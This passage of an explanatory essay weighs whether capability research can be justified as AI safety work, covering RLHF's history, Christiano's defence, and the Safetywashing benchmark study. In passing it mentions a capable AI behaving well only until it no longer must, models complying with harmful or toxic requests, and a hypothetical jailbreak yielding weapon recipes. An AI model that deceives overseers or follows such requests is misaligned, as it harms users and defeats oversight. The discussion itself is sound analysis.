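# When capability research is justified as AI safety work, and how it differs from covert cooperation

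## The question and the terms it needs

Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply. Safety research aims to make those systems less likely to cause serious harm, whether through accident or misuse. The two overlap a good deal. Some projects aim at safety and make systems more capable along the way. Others raise capability on purpose because the people running them think safety work needs stronger systems, and some are called safety research with little justification. One can ask whether any of these projects does more good than harm and, separately, whether the people running it are honest about its aims, sponsors and likely effects. A project can do well on one question and badly on the other.

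Training a language model to follow instructions better is both safety research and capability research. In a common method, people compare pairs of the model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and developers then adjust the first model so that its answers score well. The method is safety research because a system that does what people mean is less likely to hurt them through a misunderstanding. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) similarly defines an aligned system, in the narrow technical sense, as one that tries to do what its designers or users want. The method is also capability research because a model that follows instructions is more useful for nearly everything, including work that has nothing to do with safety.

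*The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on reward models, includes a questionnaire on the balance between safety and capability. The questionnaire lists "executing clear instructions" and "helpfulness" as general capabilities, alongside reasoning and planning. The paper answers that the motive for better reward modelling is safety, and that the work may also add to other capabilities.

### Capability externalities

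In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on outsiders. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses the word for the advance in general capability that safety research causes as a side effect. Suppose a researcher starting with model A could produce either model B, which does better on a safety measure but no better in general, or model C, which does better on both. Model B is clearly an improvement in safety. Model C is harder to judge, because a more intelligent system avoids more mistakes but is also more useful to someone who wants to do damage. The paper calls capability's effect on safety mixed and does not treat capability as bad in itself.

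The size of the externality depends partly on how a researcher divides up the goal. Truthfulness in a model can mean accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches how often it is right), or honesty. Raising accuracy is capability research, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise people who want a clear safety gain to work on calibration and honesty instead. They also point out that users prefer smarter models, so training a model on what users like, task by task, tends to make it smarter. Capability work can also improve safety. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, improved both accuracy and several measures of safety.

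Their remedy is to judge safety research by whether it improves safety relative to capability, which in practice means checking how closely a safety score tracks general ability. Differential technological development applies the same idea to whole technologies by speeding up protective ones relative to dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives first. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues think the approach may be particularly promising for synthetic biology and AI, and they credit Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with articulating the concept. They give the preference for low-emission technologies as an existing example. If a project brings a safeguard forward by two years and the danger it guards against by one, the safeguard gains a year on the danger. If those numbers are reversed, the safeguard loses a year, however good it is.

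All this assumes that researchers can find safety work with a small externality, and there is a serious argument that they mostly cannot. When researchers find any better way to make a system do what people want, companies put it straight into their products, because customers pay for it, and into their internal tools, which speed up their own research. Even interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, helps engineers understand what they are building and so build it faster. If this argument is right, safety advances almost always "shorten timelines", meaning they bring forward the arrival of very powerful AI.

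They can also lead a company to release a risky system. A company that would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe will release its system once the danger drops below its own limit, which may be well above what the public would accept. Hendrycks and Mazeika write risk as Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability. They mean the multiplication loosely, but a literal calculation illustrates the problem. If a method halves vulnerability but triples exposure, because three times as many people use the product, the total risk rises by 50%.

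The argument has limits. Shorter timelines are not always worse, since a long delay could allow computing hardware to accumulate and make a later breakthrough more abrupt. And if AI failures vary in severity, almost any safety work reduces the damage. Even so, nobody can tell from a project's subject alone whether it helps. That also depends on who will use the result and for what.

That question matters for misuse as well as for speed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because people with bad plans need a system that obeys them, though alignment need not have this effect in principle. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues more narrowly that the methods that stop a model from giving dangerous instructions will serve a censor equally well.

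### Four situations, and what disclosure settles

The instruction-following method could turn up in any of four situations.

In the simplest case, capability gains are a side effect of safety research. The team wants to reduce dangerous misunderstandings, and the model also becomes more useful.

A different team might pursue capability as a means to safety, making the model stronger because it thinks only a strong model will show the failure it wants to study. Hendrycks and Mazeika reject this reasoning, arguing that many neglected safety problems can be studied now, that general capability is far from neglected, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build the stronger systems. Waiting works only if those others give safety researchers access. Hendrycks and Mazeika also doubt a lab's claim that it must race ahead because its motives are purest. They think it highly dubious that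 anyone can count on keeping a large lead, and that even with one, money spent on safety research might do more good.

Some capability research is mislabeled as safety work. A team improves accuracy on ordinary tasks and presents the result as a safety gain, which critics call safetywashing. The team may believe its own claim. Funders and colleagues reward safety work, and a researcher who thinks of herself as careful may examine her own work less closely (psychologists have tested a related idea, moral licensing, in experiments).

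Covert cooperation is knowingly contributing to a harmful end while using a false description to hide the contribution, the end or the beneficiary. This excludes someone who sincerely mislabels her work, because she doesn't know she is contributing to a harmful end. It also excludes someone who openly sells to a bad customer, although the sale may still do great harm.

The table crosses the two questions from the start, with an invented project in each cell.

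| | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| **Justified** | A team publishes a method that makes models admit when they are unsure, along with its small effect on general ability. | A team discovers a trick that makes most models hand over weapon recipes. It tells the developers and keeps the trick from the public. |
| **Not justified** | A company says openly that its new training method will speed up every rival and do almost nothing for safety, and goes ahead. | A researcher builds training material for a weapons programme and describes it as a safety test. |

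Openness has practical value because outsiders can object to a project they know about, but it does not reduce how much the company in the lower left speeds up its rivals. In the upper right, secrecy protects the public. It helps to ask what a team is hiding and from whom. A good reason to conceal a method is not by itself a reason to conceal a sponsor, because the team that found the trick can withhold the method and still say who funds its work. Even a concealed sponsor does not prove a harmful aim, since companies hide contracts from competitors for ordinary commercial reasons.

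### Double effect

For the question of justification, moral philosophy has an old tool that fits the side-effect case closely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of bringing about a good result when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that result. The idea goes back to Thomas Aquinas on self-defence: a man may fend off an attacker, even fatally, if he intends to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. Joseph Mangan's version of 1949 has four conditions, all of which must hold at once:

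1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

Good intentions satisfy only one of these. A doctor may give a dying patient enough morphine to relieve severe pain, even if she foresees that it may hasten death, but she may not give a possibly lethal dose for kidney stones, even if she means well. The philosopher Michael Walzer adds that people must reduce the harm they foresee, even if this requires some sacrifice. Once doctors have safer ways to control pain, they can no longer justify the dangerous dose. By the same reasoning, a lab that can get its safety result from an existing model cannot use that result to justify building a stronger one.

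The condition about means matters most for AI. Suppose a team trains a model to follow instructions so that it will cause fewer accidents, and rivals copy the method and advance faster. Accidents would fall just as much if no rival had copied it, so the rivals' faster progress is a side effect, and the doctrine can cover it if the benefit is large enough. Now suppose a team releases a model that helps criminals, expecting the resulting damage to frighten legislators into regulating AI. Here the damage is the means to the safety benefit, so the doctrine does not cover the plan, even if the team regrets the damage.

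A lab that builds a more capable model in order to study it falls between these cases. The capability gain is its means, but the gain does not yet harm anyone, and the study would work just as well if no one ever stole the model or raced to match it. On a narrow reading, then, the lab meets the condition about means, and whether its work is justified depends only on proportion.

Critics of double effect think it is too easy to give narrow readings of this kind. Experiments by Joshua Knobe suggest that moral judgments influence whether people call a result intended or a side effect, which is a hazard for researchers classifying their own work. Warren Quinn proposed a different distinction, between harming people by deliberately involving them in one's plan and harming them in any other way. This counts against the release meant to frighten legislators, since its victims are part of the plan.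 It counts little against the lab with the strong model, because the lab's plan doesn't need the people it endangers.

The textbook cases involve deaths that someone foresees as more or less certain, whereas capability research usually only makes a bad outcome somewhat more likely. It is unclear whether that increase in risk counts as a harm in the relevant sense.

A researcher has to decide whether to take a risk before she knows if it will hurt anyone, so she can't use a rule that counts a risk as a harm only if it does. But counting every added risk as a harm, and holding it to all four conditions, seems too strict. A laboratory that keeps a live virus to make a vaccine creates a hazard as a means to its goal, and few people would forbid it for that reason alone.

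The most workable position is probably to weigh an added risk by its expected harm under the condition of proportion, and to apply the condition about means only to plans that need the harm to happen. If a project adds a one in ten thousand chance of an accident that kills a million people, the expected harm is a hundred deaths, and the project needs a benefit large enough to match. The drawback is that double effect, applied to AI, becomes mostly a weighing of harms and benefits. This position also leaves open how consent should count. The dying patient, or someone acting for her, agrees to the morphine, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such agreement does not fit naturally under proportion. Most people exposed to the risks of AI research have not agreed to them.

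### Helping someone else do wrong

Double effect deals with a single person whose act has two effects. Often, however, a researcher does something harmless in itself and a company or government does the harm. Catholic moral theology has a separate principle for this, the principle of cooperation. *The Principle of Cooperation* (Keenan and Kopfensteiner, 1995) explains that it concerns two agents, one of whom does wrong or will do it regardless, and that it helps the other limit her involvement. *Avoiding illicit connection with evil* (Flannery, 2021) traces the principle's main distinction, which the moral theologian Alphonsus Liguori later adopted, to a tradition that took shape in the century before 1679.

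That distinction is between formal and material cooperation. Formal cooperation, in which the helper shares the wrongdoer's aim, is always wrong. Material cooperation, in which she contributes without sharing that aim, can be permissible. *America* (2004) gives the textbook case of a mail carrier who delivers pornography on his route. It argues that the whole principle would fail if merely knowing what was in his bag made him a formal cooperator.

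However, it is not enough for a helper to say that she does not share the aim. Keenan and Kopfensteiner describe implicit formal cooperation, in which the helper denies the intention but nothing else explains her conduct. Their example is a judge who hears only divorce cases while claiming to disapprove of divorce. A laboratory would be in a similar position if every project it called safety work produced what one military client wanted.

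Material cooperation can be immediate or mediate. It is immediate when the helper does the same act as the wrongdoer, and mediate when the two acts can still be told apart. A nurse who prepares an operating theatre does the same work whether or not the operation is wrong, so her help is mediate. If she performs the operation herself, her help is immediate, which Keenan and Kopfensteiner allow only in some cases of duress. *Principle of Cooperation in Evil*, from the National Catholic Bioethics Center (NCBC), instead defines help as immediate when the wrong could not happen without it. The two definitions can classify the same AI work in opposite ways. A general-purpose training method might be indispensable to a harmful product, which would make developing it immediate cooperation under the NCBC definition, but mediate under the first because developing the method is an entirely different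 act from making or using the product.

Mediate help ranges from proximate to remote, depending on how close it is to the act. NCBC (2013) gives the examples of a pharmacy technician who brings an abortion pill to a patient's room, which is proximate, and a janitor who cleans a laboratory that performs in vitro fertilisation, which is remote. People can use this scale without sharing the Church's view of either procedure. Even remote help requires a proportionate reason, meaning a good to achieve or an evil to avoid that is large enough to justify the help.

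Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin gave a secular account of the same subject in their 2013 book *On Complicity and Compromise*. In a later summary with the same title, Lepora and Goodin (2017) define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out the wrong together are more than complicit, while someone who forgives it after it is completely over may be less than complicit.

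Their threshold for complicity is low. According to *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024), a person is complicit if she voluntarily contributes to wrongdoing and knows, or is to blame for not knowing, both that she is contributing and that it is wrong. She need not share its purpose. A complicit person has to justify her contribution, and she may be able to. A review of the book, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, cites Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the German war effort while protecting more than a thousand Jews from the Holocaust.

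Above the threshold, the blame comes in degrees. The blog post *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives their formula:

Blame = (Responsibility × Badness × Contribution) + (Responsibility × Shared purpose)

Responsibility covers how freely the person acted and how much she knew. Badness is how bad the main wrong was. Contribution covers how central her part was, how close it was to the wrong in the chain of causes, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether she helped make the plan or only followed it. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has zero responsibility, so his blame is zero. The second half of the formula leaves out badness, so sharing a pickpocket's purpose adds as much blame as sharing a murderer's, which makes the formula safer to use as a checklist than as a calculation.

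Centrality bears on the most common defence in AI research, that somebody else would have done the work anyway. Extracts from the book, posted as *Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. On Complicity and Compromise (2013)*, define centrality as the share of the ways the wrong might come about, weighted by likelihood, in which the contribution is necessary. An easily replaced contributor therefore has low centrality. The philosopher Gregory Mellema takes a stricter view, which *An ethical defense of safer supply* summarises. He holds that someone who sells a murderer the gun is complicit even if the murderer could have bought it next door, and that making a harm more likely is itself a way of being complicit in it.

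### One project under both schemes

Suppose a university group publishes the instruction-following method, and a company uses it to build a chatbot that it sells to a government ministry. The ministry instructs the chatbot to deny that a massacre took place, and better instruction-following makes the denial more effective. The group learns of the sale but keeps supplying the company with improvements because the fees pay for its other safety research.

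In Catholic terms, the group is not cooperating formally, since it does not want the massacre denied. Its help is mediate on Keenan and Kopfensteiner's definition, because it would do exactly the same work for a hospital's chatbot. On the NCBC's definition, whether the help is mediate depends on whether the ministry could manage without the method. The help is fairly remote because the company stands between the group and the ministry, but it becomes less remote if the improvements start to address the ministry's complaints. The remaining question is proportion, which here depends on how much good the fees do and whether the group could find the money elsewhere.

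Under Lepora and Goodin's scheme, when the group learned of the sale matters much more. To illustrate with invented numbers, each factor is scored from 0 to 1, and badness is set at 0.8. When the group first published, it had only a vague idea that a censor might use the method, so responsibility and contribution might both be 0.2, and blame comes to 0.03. Once it knows about the sale and keeps supplying improvements, responsibility rises to 0.9 and contribution to 0.5, and blame comes to 0.36. If some members also partly approve of the ministry's aims, a shared purpose of 0.5 adds 0.45 to the blame. If the group goes to the ministry and tunes the chatbot to deny the massacre, it has probably gone beyond complicity and become a joint wrongdoer. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* makes this distinction between a researcher who improves facial recognition in general and consultants who install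 a tracking system for an oppressive regime.

Suppose finally that the group reports the fees to its university as income from "multilingual safety testing". The formula has no factor for this false report, and the Catholic distinctions do not depend on it either, except as a hint of what the group really intends. Stanbury and colleagues add a separate term, duplicity, for actively concealing information, which they say brings a further layer of responsibility on top of whatever else people have done. Although the false entry does not make the chatbot any better at denying the massacre, it keeps the university from finding out about a contract it might have cancelled, and it turns material cooperation into covert cooperation.

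## How a safety method, learning from human feedback, became part of ChatGPT

The instruction-following method described above is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers worried about the long-term dangers of AI did much of the early work on it, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. The debate over whether those researchers should have done that work has become one of the most closely argued cases of a capability externality in AI, partly because one of them defended it publicly and gave numerical estimates of the harm.

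### How the method works

A pretrained language model continues text and has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes a request, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, responded with three more story assignments. After RLHF, the model wrote the story.

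Their version of the method has three steps:

1. Contractors write good answers to sample requests, and developers train the model to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model produces several answers to the same request, and contractors rank them. Developers use the rankings to train the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. The language model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

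Nobody has to read the answers in step 3, so a limited stock of human judgments goes a long way.

The mathematics of step 2 is short. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), developers read those scores as a prediction that a person will prefer A with probability

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the difference between the scores matters, as with the Elo ratings of two chess players. Training then reduces the loss, which measures how badly the prediction missed:

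loss = −ln P(the answer the person preferred)

Suppose answer A scores 1 and answer B scores 0. The predicted chance that a person prefers A is then 73%. If the person chooses A, the loss is 0.31, and a small adjustment that widens the gap to 2 points would raise the prediction to 88% and cut the loss to 0.13. If the person chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and training raises B's score relative to A's. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers at a time, because a ranking of nine yields 36 such pairs.

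The reward model only approximates human judgment. If developers train against it for too long, they get answers that score well and that people would dislike. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty in step 3 for drifting away from the model that came out of step 1:

training score = r(answer) − β × ln(new probability of the answer / old probability)

If β is 0.1, for example, a sensible answer that scores 2.0 and that training has made 20 times as likely scores 1.70 after the penalty. A strange answer that scores 2.5 but has become 10,000 times as likely drops to 1.58, below the sensible one.

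### From simulated robots to a product

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents, not language models. They started from the problem that nobody knows how to write down a reward for a task like scrambling an egg, and that a system trained on a crude substitute will often satisfy the substitute and not the person. They connected this to existing concerns about misalignment and called the ability to communicate our real objectives a significant step towards addressing them. In the same introduction, they wrote that solving the problem could extend the reach of machine learning generally, so they disclosed the likely capability gain along with the safety aim.

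In the experiments, contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds per pair. Between 30 minutes and five hours of this feedback was enough for most of the standard tasks, and the contractors saw less than 1% of what the system did. With about an hour of feedback, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Christiano recalls that most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical. A first attempt to apply the method to language models that year did not look promising, but a larger team at OpenAI completed one in 2019. By the time Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, some of his colleagues were putting the method into production. TIME describes him as one of the method's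 principal architects.

The production work led to InstructGPT, for which Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and trained models of several sizes. The contractors preferred the answers of the smallest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. On tasks that required the model to stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about a quarter fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be toxic. Ouyang and colleagues say its greatest limitation may be that it mostly follows instructions even when the result could do harm.

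Steps 1 and 3 used less than 2% of the computing that had gone into pretraining GPT-3, and Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers, spending on aligning existing models was then better value than spending on larger ones. They also worry that a high "alignment tax", their term for the performance a developer gives up for alignment, would encourage developers to use unaligned models. The method was therefore supposed to improve safety partly through its commercial appeal. Under double effect, this makes the product's usefulness a means to safety rather than a side effect, though rivals' faster progress can still count as a side effect.

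InstructGPT also shows how hard it is to measure a capability externality. RLHF initially lowered the model's scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation, and the team recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original pretraining into the RLHF training. A funder who judged the project by those scores would have seen almost no externality, even though customers got a far more useful product.

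OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, having trained it on conversations by much the same method. Developers still use RLHF, but now as one stage among several. An AI model often does part of the comparing in place of a person, and some developers train directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model. For mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, developers reward correct answers, and much of the recent progress in reasoning comes from this training. Human preferences matter most where no such check exists, for example in judging whether an answer to an open-ended question is helpful and when the model should refuse.

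### Christiano's defence

Christiano published his defence in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people evaluate what it does, perhaps with help from AI, and train it to do what they rate highly. He expected simple versions to have problems, because people are bad at judging the consequences of complicated actions and a capable system might behave well only until it no longer had to.

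The fixes that interested him use the same components as RLHF. In debate, for example, AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, and developers train them on the verdicts. Learning from human judgments had to work before anyone could test that, and few people would take an objection to RLHF seriously before anyone had built it. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a forum post on the method's weaknesses, quotes him calling it a "basic solution" meant to make harder problems easier to work on. He adds that researchers learn more about how a method fails by building it than by arguing about it, and that a safety community that avoided everything useful would end up with no engineers.

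He thinks that to count as safety research, each RLHF project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure, such as a model giving wrong answers in areas where its overseers cannot tell that they are wrong.

As for the harm, he guesses that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early language-model training, sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He thinks the effect was small because imitating good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, safety researchers are a small part of the field, and companies would have adopted something like RLHF anyway once it was worth money to them.

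He also argues that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, meaning abilities that existing models have but nobody has yet drawn out. People would have underestimated AI for longer and then reacted more abruptly.

### Would someone else have done it?

A reader commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* objected that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they would not have. Christiano replied that most science makes things happen sooner than they otherwise would, and that any harm has to be compared with the benefits before anyone calls the overall effect negative.

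That reply is correct but incomplete. If someone else would have developed RLHF two years later, the early work brought forward both the safety research and the commercial product by two years, so appealing to what others would have done reduces the benefit as much as the harm. Christiano's defense requires that the early work sped up safety research more than the product. Elsewhere in the discussion, he argues that it did, because his team worked on RLHF before it mattered commercially and others would have had it ready by the time it became commercially important. On his account, safety researchers gained several years, while the product arrived roughly when it would have anyway.

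The evidence for this is weaker than Christiano suggests. His most persistent critic in the comments pointed out that, when ChatGPT came out, the only other laboratory with a working RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. Christiano answered that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, specialized in reinforcement learning and would have done RLHF or something equally good. The critic replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety. The critic's method seems right to me, because finding out what would have happened without safety researchers requires looking at people they did not influence.

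Christiano concedes that most of the follow-up research he had hoped for did not work well with GPT-3 and began to work only with later models. He had misjudged the necessary model size by a factor of about 100, so safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied things that work on small models. This shortens the head start on which his defence depends. He thinks the stronger criticism of safety-minded people is that they helped train large language models at all.

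### How much it sped things up

Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF is partly testable. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with a model of the same size that had only been through step 1, and contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time (50% would be a tie). That is a clear advantage, though the figure measures how often people preferred the answers, not by how much. Christiano was thinking of two later OpenAI models, one fine-tuned on highly rated answers and the other trained with RLHF, and he saw only modest differences between them. That comparison is also imperfect, because OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models.

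Average quality may also be the wrong measure. One commenter suggested that RLHF does much more to prevent bad answers than to improve good ones, and a company deciding whether to launch a chatbot worries mostly about the bad ones. The critic cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, which behaved so erratically that he considered it commercially unviable. He guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but another commenter blamed poor training data.

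Christiano attributes ChatGPT's success mainly to its free and convenient chat interface, and to the public not having noticed how good language models had become. He expected people to notice by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. The critic saw the product itself as decisive and cited an estimate by the bank UBS that it reached 100 million monthly users within two months.

They then tried to estimate the acceleration. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to AI investment, out of a 2023 total of $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2% to 5%. He thought this increase would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, forward by one or two weeks, and he estimated the effect of the whole ChatGPT release at one to four weeks. The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks,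 because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending and because Google and Microsoft were now racing each other. He also credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks.

These are guesses, and the investment total is especially doubtful. Still, the two sides ended up much closer than they began. They now disagree mainly about how much of ChatGPT's success to credit to RLHF, and how much worse a race between large companies is than the same amount of progress without one.

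*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, attacks Christiano's reasoning more generally. It argues that progress compounds, so a small push now can bring catastrophe much closer, and that many small pushes, each excused by a different researcher, will add up to a large one. Since money and prestige already favour capability research, it argues that no one should justify such research as helping alignment without overwhelming evidence.

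A commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* explained why the point about compounding is mistaken as it stands. Suppose capability doubles every year and a discovery raises it by 5% overnight. The rest of the field would have needed about 26 days to make that gain, so every later milestone arrives about 26 days early. The time saved is also constant in any model where the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached.

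A discovery that attracts permanent new investment permanently speeds up progress. If AGI was ten years away and progress became 2% faster from now on, AGI would arrive about ten weeks early. So the argument over ChatGPT's effect on investment matters much more than the argument over how clever RLHF was.

### An estimate for safety research as a whole

A comment in the wider forum debate offers a simple way to weigh the side effects of safety research in general. It uses three numbers:

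- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, which the comment puts at 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety.
- B is how much a safety researcher who ignores side effects speeds up capability, compared with someone working on capability directly. The comment suggests 10%.
- C is how many times worse it is to speed up capability by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. The comment suggests 10.

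The harm, as a share of the benefit, is A × B × C. If A is 10%, safety researchers add 10% × 10% = 1% to capability progress over a year, or about 3.7 days. At ten to one, that cancels 37 days of safety progress, or 10% of the year's work. If A is 1%, the harm is 1% of the benefit. The figure is lower for a small safety community because each member accounts for a larger share of all safety progress.

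The result reaches 100%, where harm equals benefit, under several combinations that people in the debate take seriously:

| A | B | C | Harm as a share of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10 | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 10 | 10% |
| 10% | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| 1% | 1,000% | 10 | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 100 | 100% |
| 10% | 1,000% | 10 | 1,000% |

B is the most disputed number. According to the comment, many people in the safety community would put it near 100%, or nearer 1,000% for good alignment work, which would mean that a good alignment researcher speeds up capability ten times as much as an ordinary capability researcher. The comment's author then adjusts the estimate of harm downward, to a final figure of about 1%, reasoning that computing power and experience with products also bring powerful AI closer, so research accounts for perhaps less than 30% of the total.

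A single project can greatly raise the average B. Suppose 999 of a thousand safety projects have a B of 5%, while the last does as much for capability as a thousand ordinary capability projects. The average B is then about 105%. With A at 10% and C at 10, that one project raises the harm from 5% of the benefit to about 105%. Someone who looked only at the other 999 would not have seen this coming. RLHF is the obvious candidate for such a project, so it needs its own calculation.

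If RLHF brought AGI forward by four days, then with C at 10 it had to advance safety research by 40 days to make up for that, which seems easy for work that so many later alignment methods rely on. If it brought AGI forward by six weeks, in the middle of the range implied by the critic's figures, it had to advance safety research by more than a year, which is doubtful given Christiano's admission about the follow-up work. But according to the comment, C was much lower in earlier years, when people were doing less that would help them prepare for powerful AI. With C at 3, six weeks of acceleration would require about four months of safety progress, which is plausible.

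The formula also assumes that safety research makes people safer. The comment suggests that many who call a project harmful on balance actually doubt that it helps at all. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) gives a reason for that doubt that applies even if alignment succeeds. He thinks the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it would give to whoever uses it, including the power to create dangerous technologies. He also thinks much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If he is right, better control over AI systems removes only part of the danger, and a small capability externality can outweigh that benefit.

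### Against avoiding everything that improves capability

In response to RLHF, safety researchers could adopt a rule against any work that also makes AI more capable. The main argument against this rule is that it would exclude most work on problems AI systems actually have, because customers will pay for almost any solution to them, such as a way to stop a model from confidently stating falsehoods. Researchers who followed the rule would give up realistic approaches to safety in return for a small delay in AI progress.

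Such a rule also does more damage than it appears to. If researchers abandon 30% of topics, they crowd into the remaining 70%, where they duplicate one another's work and the easy results run out. The commenter who gave the three numbers guesses that this does at least two to four times as much damage as reducing work on every topic evenly.

A related mistake is to compare projects only by their ratio of safety to capability. Suppose that, for the same labour, one project yields 1 unit of safety and no capability, while another yields 10 units of safety and 1 of capability. The first has the better ratio, but the second is better overall unless a unit of capability does more harm than 9 units of safety do good.

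Defenders of a strict rule reply, with good reason, that people are bad at weighing the benefits and harms of their own work. A researcher whose employer profits from capability gains, and whose colleagues admire them, will tend to underestimate the harm. A simple rule to keep capability gains as small as possible may therefore lead to better decisions than judging case by case, even though it sometimes forbids a good project. Defenders also distinguish general capability from commercial value, and cite work on detecting anomalies, hidden backdoors and dishonesty, which they say improves safety with little effect on general ability. These arguments support a strong preference for such work, and a demand that anyone who departs from it give figures for the benefit and harm, but they do not support a ban on other work, because that would exclude projects whose benefit is many times their harm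 on any plausible figures.

Some opponents of the rule would apply restraint later, when a company launches a product. They think critics should object to launches that generate hype, but not to the research that improved the product. Anthropic, for example, had trained a conversational assistant much like ChatGPT well before ChatGPT came out, and had used it for research without publicity. But researchers inside a company seldom control its launches. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT largely on requests from OpenAI's customers, so they had good reason to expect that OpenAI would sell the result.

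## Safety benchmarks that mostly measure capability

Developers usually support the claim that a new model is safer than the old one with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Such a claim should be easier to settle than the dispute over RLHF, which depended on guesses about what companies would otherwise have done. But if models get better at a safety benchmark whenever they get better at everything else, a developer can report a safety gain after merely training a bigger model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how common such benchmarks are. Most of the team, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit.

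The title "Safetywashing" imitates "greenwashing", which means making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. A writer on an AI safety forum proposed the word for projects that people misleadingly present as helping with alignment, although a reader recalled hearing it among AI ethicists in 2018. The writer's example was a start-up that was training models to operate every kind of software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Greenwashing can be sincere and even do some good. Some hoteliers who put up signs asking guests to reuse their towels do care about the environment, and the signs probably save some water.

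Ren and colleagues describe three ways safetywashing can arise without anyone lying. People assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies under public pressure choose flattering measures, and researchers describe their work in terms that grantmakers like.

### Reducing twelve tests to one score

Ren and colleagues collected results on 12 capability tests for each of 26 chat models and 27 base models, which are pretrained models not yet tuned for conversation. All the models had publicly available weights. The tests covered areas such as school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning.

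The tests use different scales, so the team first put every result into standard units, where 0 is the average model and 1 is one standard deviation above it. They then combined the twelve results into a weighted sum:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's result on the first test in standard units, and w₁ is the weight of that test. Principal component analysis sets the weights to spread the models out as far as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights alone would increase the spread. When models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, the weighted sum works as an overall grade. If all twelve weights were equal, each would be 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every test would score about 3.5.

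This single score, the first principal component, captured 71% of the variation among chat models and 78% among base models. Chat models' scores ranged from −7.56, for a very small model in Alibaba's Qwen series, to 4.85, for Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B.

The team then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, reversing benchmarks where necessary so that a higher number always meant safer. This correlation depends only on the order of the models. It is 1 (or 100%) if both scores put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

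### Five invented models

The formula for the rank correlation, when there are no ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

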